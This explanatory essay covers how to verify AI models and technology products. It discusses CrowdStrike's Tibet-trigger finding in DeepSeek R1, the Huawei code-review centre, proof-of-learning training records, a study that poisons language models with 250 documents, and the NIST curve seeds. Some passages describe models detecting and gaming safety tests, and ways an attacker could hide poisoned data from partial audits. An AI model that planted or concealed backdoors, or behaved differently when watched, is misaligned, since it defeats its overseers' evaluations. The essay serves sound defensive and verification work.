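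This failure is fairly weak evidence against CrowdStrike's result. With 100 answers for each trigger, an increase from 19% to 27.2% would be statistically significant less than a third of the time. The rating model also labeled 85% of R1's answers vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase and suggests that the tasks or standards were very different from CrowdStrike's. The researchers had no background in security and acknowledged that their approach might be at fault. Even so, CrowdStrike's result remains unconfirmed, and the effect of words such as "Tibet" may be much smaller than the company's headline suggests.

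### A planted trigger or a side effect

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to comply taught it to associate certain groups with bad things. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject makes a model behave badly elsewhere. If the effect is real and this explanation is right, R1 has something like the natural backdoors that TrojAI's researchers found, which nobody planted.

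Others were quicker to see intent. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs* accused DeepSeek of "weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance". Uren quotes Congressman Darin LaHood, who said the research showed that the party "will use any tool at its disposal" against American security.

The Washington Post also considered sabotage and more ordinary explanations, such as a shortage of training material about programming in Tibet. The wording of the prompt might matter too. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that models write more vulnerable code when a request is unclear, incomplete or inconsistent, although mentioning Tibet doesn't obviously make a request any of these.

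How far the behaviour spreads can help distinguish sabotage from a side effect. A saboteur can limit a trigger to a few chosen words, whereas a learned association should spread to related words, other kinds of task and other disliked groups. The Islamic State result fits a learned association. So does the finding in CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* that DeepSeek switched to Chinese official positions in about a quarter of its answers on sensitive topics, even when the question was about another country. But an association that broad might be expected to affect R1's programming in general, and the MATS researchers found no sign of that.

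The flaws in CrowdStrike's main example also look more like poor work than deliberate sabotage. R1 wrote passwords or other secrets directly into the program and handled users' data unsafely, but the code was invalid and could not have run. A saboteur would want code that works, so that the customer installs it, and would probably want the same exploitable flaw each time.

The small size of the effect also supports this conclusion, though less strongly. The planted phrases in the Gaperon models worked up to 99% of the time, but a careful attacker might prefer a weak effect because it is deniable.

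A more direct test would be to train a similar model to follow the party's positions, without any insecure code in the training data, and then repeat CrowdStrike's experiment. If the flaws appeared, they could be explained without sabotage. Ruling out sabotage in R1 would still require DeepSeek's training data and records.

### No instruction to point to

Researchers don't yet agree that there is anything in R1 that needs explaining. In the dispute over Contec's patient monitor, both sides could point to the same instructions in the firmware, and they argued mainly about why those instructions were there.

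Nor can anyone point to a particular insecure answer as the work of the trigger. If the rate rises from r₀ to r₁, the share of insecure answers that would not otherwise have occurred is at least

(r₁ − r₀) / r₁

By CrowdStrike's figures, mentioning Tibet accounts for 8.2/27.2, or about 30%, of the flawed answers to prompts that mention it. The other 70% could have occurred without the mention, and nothing in an individual answer shows which kind it is. A customer who found a flaw in code for a Tibetan client could not show that politics caused it.

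The refusals are closer to the firmware case, because anyone can see them and read the reasoning that preceded them. CrowdStrike could also show that they came from the weights, not an outside filter. But it could not identify which weights were responsible, let alone who had intended the refusals.

### Triggers that nobody thought to try

CrowdStrike admits that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate. It tested only triggers from a list that people wrote in advance, so it would have missed a secret phrase or an unexpected combination of conditions. The tools that might find such a trigger are mostly untested on models as large as R1, which has 671 billion weights. The largest language models in TrojAI had 9 billion.

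Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never detecting tests to doing so nearly as often as American models. In one test, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. A model with a planted behaviour could use the same ability to hide that behaviour from evaluators.

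In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that Chinese models may differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". They also pointed out that companies can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. A customer may therefore be using a DeepSeek model without knowing that CAISI's results apply to it.

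## Huawei equipment and the problem of checking how a product was built

The Chinese telecoms company Huawei let British reviewers see far more than DeepSeek has shown outsiders. A centre in Oxfordshire examined the source code of equipment that Huawei sold to British phone and broadband companies, so its staff did not have to work backwards from a memory chip, as the analysts of the Contec monitor did. They found hundreds of flaws, but for most of a decade they could not show that the code they read was the code running in the networks.

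### A review centre that belonged to the supplier

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in November 2010 under an agreement between the company and the British government. It was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, decided which products were in the evaluation centre's scope. From 2014, a board oversaw the work, with the agency's head as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy chair.

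The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). That year they completed 39 product evaluations and moved into a building secure enough to hold all of Huawei's source code, where they could also run copies of the operators' networks. The NCSC wanted them to examine every relevant product at least once every two years, and on average they did.

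Huawei owned the centre that reviewed its equipment. Because this was a conflict of interest, the accountants Ernst & Young checked every year whether the centre could act independently of Huawei's headquarters. They found no major problems, but the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) mentions three cases in which Huawei received a report about minor flaws before the government or the operators did.

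### Hundreds of ordinary mistakes

The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators in 2018 and significantly more in 2019. Many were serious but elementary, such as default passwords, weak cryptography and code that let an overlong message from outside overwrite part of the device's memory.

Huawei also kept poor track of the third-party software it used. According to Dark Reading's *UK Watchdog Criticizes Huawei for Lax Software Security, Development*, one product contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and 304 partial copies of 14 versions. Some of the code had publicly known flaws dating back to 2006.

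The reviewers found that some programmers had redefined the names of safe functions so that they called unsafe ones, which Huawei's coding rules discouraged. The NCSC thought developers might be hiding bad habits instead of fixing them. An automatic check that searched only for the unsafe functions' names would have passed this code.

In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's fixed-line equipment, and operators had to take what the board called extraordinary action to protect their networks. Huawei fixed the flaws but added a command that switched off other protections.

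All this was harder because four British operators used five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. Huawei said the versions came from a global product line, but the board saw no evidence of this, so the centre could not rely on reviews done in other countries.

### Rebuilding a program to check its source

A reviewer who has read a program's source code still needs to know that the supplier compiled that same code. The natural check is to compile it again and compare the result with the supplier's compiled file.

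Suppose the source code for a door lock is a single rule, "open if the code is 4711". The supplier compiles it on 3 March, and the compiler stores the date in the finished file. A reviewer compiles the same rule on 4 March. The two files do the same thing, but their hashes differ because of the dates. If the supplier had secretly added "or 9999" to the rule, the hashes would also differ, and a reviewer who was used to harmless mismatches might not investigate.

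A reproducible build removes the harmless differences. Both sides use the same compiler version and settings, process the files in the same order and replace the current date with an agreed one. Rebuilding the same source code then produces an identical file, so the reviewer can treat any mismatch as a problem. The comparison would still miss malicious code if a backdoored compiler inserted it into both files.

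The Huawei centre aimed for a slightly weaker standard called binary equivalence, in which the two files may differ as long as someone can explain every difference. Its first attempt, in 2011, failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code and build tools in December 2016. The centre then achieved a repeatable build of one product, but no British operator could install that version because their networks did not meet its requirements.

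Work on more products showed that Huawei compiled its software on virtual machines that still contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some of its tools were so old that their makers no longer supported them, and some did not produce the same output every time. The 2019 report concluded that, until Huawei corrected these problems, nobody could be confident that the centre had examined exactly the code used in British networks.

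By the end of 2019, the centre had verified eight builds. The NCSC still doubted that this would last, because Huawei treated each match as a special project rather than a routine result of its build process. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), Huawei had promised that from December 2020 there would be binary equivalence for all official releases of the network products it sold in Britain.

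The board also warned that a match does not show whether the code is well written or secure. Comparing a chip with its design file has the same limit.

### Limited assurance

The board's confidence fell as the centre learned more. In its 2016 annual report, the board advised the government that the risks from Huawei's equipment had been "sufficiently mitigated". In a later report, quoted in Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware*, it offered "only limited assurance", and it kept to that judgement in 2019 and 2020. The board called the centre's staff world-class and did not blame them. It could offer even limited assurance only because their work had made the flaws fairly well understood.

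The NCSC believed that the flaws came from poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state, and the long list of basic errors supports that view. But this explanation covered only the flaws that the centre had found, and it did not rule out a backdoor. A deliberate memory error would look much like the accidental ones around it, and any attacker who knew about either could exploit it.

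Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* said that the company took the concerns very seriously. Huawei had already announced that it would spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software engineering. By 2021 it had fixed most of the specific problems the board had raised, but the board saw no overall improvement in quality during 2020.

Government policy changed for another reason, American sanctions. In January 2020, ministers set conditions for operators' use of high-risk suppliers, including, for Huawei, that the centre's work continue. In May, the United States tightened its sanctions on the company. Huawei had already begun replacing American components, and the centre expected examining hardware to take much more effort. The NCSC now feared that it could not give enough assurance about some future products and advised operators to stop buying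 them. In July, the government announced that Huawei's equipment would have to leave Britain's 5G networks by 2027.

The board's account of these decisions does not mention a backdoor. After ten years of access, the reviewers knew a lot about particular products, but much less about what Huawei would build next with different parts.

### Running the training again

For a neural network, the training data and code correspond to the source code, and the weights correspond to the compiled program. The equivalent of a reproducible build would be to repeat the training and check that it gives the same weights.

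Cost is one obstacle. A common estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

Training a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²² operations. A hundred processors that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about six days. With ten times as many weights and ten times as much text, the same processors would need more than a year and a half. A software reviewer can often rebuild a program in minutes or hours, but independently rerunning a leading model's training would require about as much computing power as its developer used.

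The rerun might also give different weights, even if the developer supplies the random seed. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000 and rounds the result to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split long sums among many units, and the order can vary between runs or between types of processor. Each difference is tiny, but training feeds every result into the next step, so the differences can grow.

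Developers may also be unwilling or unable to hand over their training data, which can include private conversations and licensed text. An arrangement like Huawei's might partly solve this, since cleared reviewers could work in a secure building without taking the data away, but rerunning the training would still cost as much.

### Checking a record of the training

A developer can reduce the work of verification by keeping a training record that others can check in part. During training, it saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in each interval. It also publishes a hash of each entry at the time, so that it cannot change the record later without detection. A reviewer then chooses a few intervals, loads the weights saved at the start of each, repeats the training up to the next save and compares the results.

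Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a scheme of this kind, called proof-of-learning, in 2021 and tested it on image classifiers. The reviewer has to accept small differences because of the rounding problem, and other researchers soon found ways to forge records that stayed within the tolerance. In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud added a check that relies on memorisation. A language model predicts text slightly better for a while after training on it, so a reviewer can test the saved weights for this effect on the data listed in the record. Their checks caught the forgeries known at the time.

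In 2024, Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh proposed a method for handling the rounding problem. The developer calculates with more precision than it needs, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded the borderline cases. A reviewer with a different type of processor can then follow the recorded choices and get identical weights. The researchers demonstrated the method on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards.

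Cryptography could protect private data, because a zero-knowledge proof can show that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing its inputs. But producing such a proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself, which is a severe drawback when the calculation is training a large model.

None of these methods shows that the data was harmless. If a developer lists poisoned documents in its record, the replay will still match. Somebody has to review the data, just as somebody had to read Huawei's source code.

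### What 250 documents can do

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned documents for a large model as for a small one. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, so larger models would have required more poisoned documents because they train on more text.

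The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random. Each poisoned document contained an extract from an ordinary document, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The team wanted the models to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The team measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and an increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

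The number of poisoned examples also determined how well the attack worked when the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one backdoor. The pretraining attacks had simple payloads and the largest model had 13 billion weights, so the same number of poisoned examples might not be enough for a subtler behaviour or a much larger model.

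For someone reviewing the data, the result is discouraging. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, there were roughly 155 million documents, and about one in 619,000 was poisoned. The number a reviewer would have to read at random for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is

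ln(20) / (1/619,000) ≈ 1.85 million

At a minute per document, the review would take more than 15 years of full-time work. If 250 documents were also enough to poison a model trained on ten times as much text, the reviewer would have to read ten times as many documents.

Software could scan every document, but it would need a very low false-alarm rate. A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in 1,000 would produce about 155,000 false alarms, so even if it caught every poisoned document, only about 1 in 620 flagged documents would be poisoned. Random tokens are easy to recognise, but in another of the team's experiments the payload was a switch from English to German, and a document that changes language halfway through is much less suspicious.

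The result also matters for a reviewer who replays only part of the training. Suppose the record has 1,000 intervals and a dishonest developer has omitted the poisoned documents from it. If the documents are spread over the whole run, a reviewer who replays ten intervals has about a 92% chance of including an affected one, although the replay might not reveal the omission if a single missing document changes the weights by less than the tolerance. But the team also planted the language-switching backdoor in a half-trained model within a few hundred steps. If an attacker fits all the poison into three intervals, the chance of replaying an affected one falls to about 3%. Later clean training can weaken a backdoor, so an attacker would probably insert it near the end. A reviewer should therefore always replay the last few intervals.

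Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it uses. They recommend checking a model's provenance (where it came from and how it was made) as one of several defences.

### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

A good record of how something was made can sometimes settle doubts that inspection cannot. A recent example concerns a few numbers in a cryptographic standard that NIST adopted in 2000. The standard includes curves of the form

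y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

where p is a large prime number. Websites use these curves to prove their identity. For almost every b, the resulting curve should be secure, but an expert might know of rare values that make it weak. The standard therefore derives b by hashing another number, called a seed. This prevents anyone from choosing a weak b and working backwards to a seed. It does not prevent them from trying one seed after another until a weak curve turns up.

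*Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, 2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining them. People had reason to be suspicious because, as *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) points out, the NSA had put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who generated the seeds, remembered hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". He could not recall the exact words, and nobody managed to reproduce the seeds.

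In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic, with the help of the company's model Claude, found the real method used to generate the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes how it works. The program started drand48, a standard random number generator, from the current time in seconds. It turned every 20 bytes of output into a candidate seed and rejected those that gave unsuitable curves. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd candidate from a run that started on 16 August 1997 at 01:52:34 UTC. Valsorda, who had offered a prize for the answer, confirmed the result with his own version of the program.

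One detail remains unexplained, which is that the NSA skipped about half of the seeds that seem to meet the requirements. Valsorda allowed for this when he estimated how much choice the agency could have had. There are about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998. If the NSA could pick any of them, and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each, it had

63 million × 16 ≈ 1 billion ≈ 2³⁰

options. The best-known theory of how it might have planted a weakness, by the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, assumed about 2⁷⁰, or a trillion times as many.

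Cook's claim that the discovery showed the curves had no backdoor in their seeds is slightly too strong. With a billion options, the NSA could still have found a curve with a secret weakness that affects one curve in a million. But outside cryptographers have studied these curves for more than 25 years and would probably have noticed a weakness that common.

Coincidence is also extremely unlikely. A seed has 160 bits, so the chance that an unrelated seed would appear among 2³⁰ options is about 1 in 2¹³⁰. The same program reproduces the seeds of all five curves.

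Solinas seems to have acted in good faith and misremembered. If the NSA had published the program and the starting times in 2000, anyone could have checked them. The researchers could reconstruct them 29 years later because the program was short and its only secret input was a time within a fairly narrow range. A large training run depends on too many choices of data, order and settings for anyone to guess them afterwards, so its developer has to record them during training.
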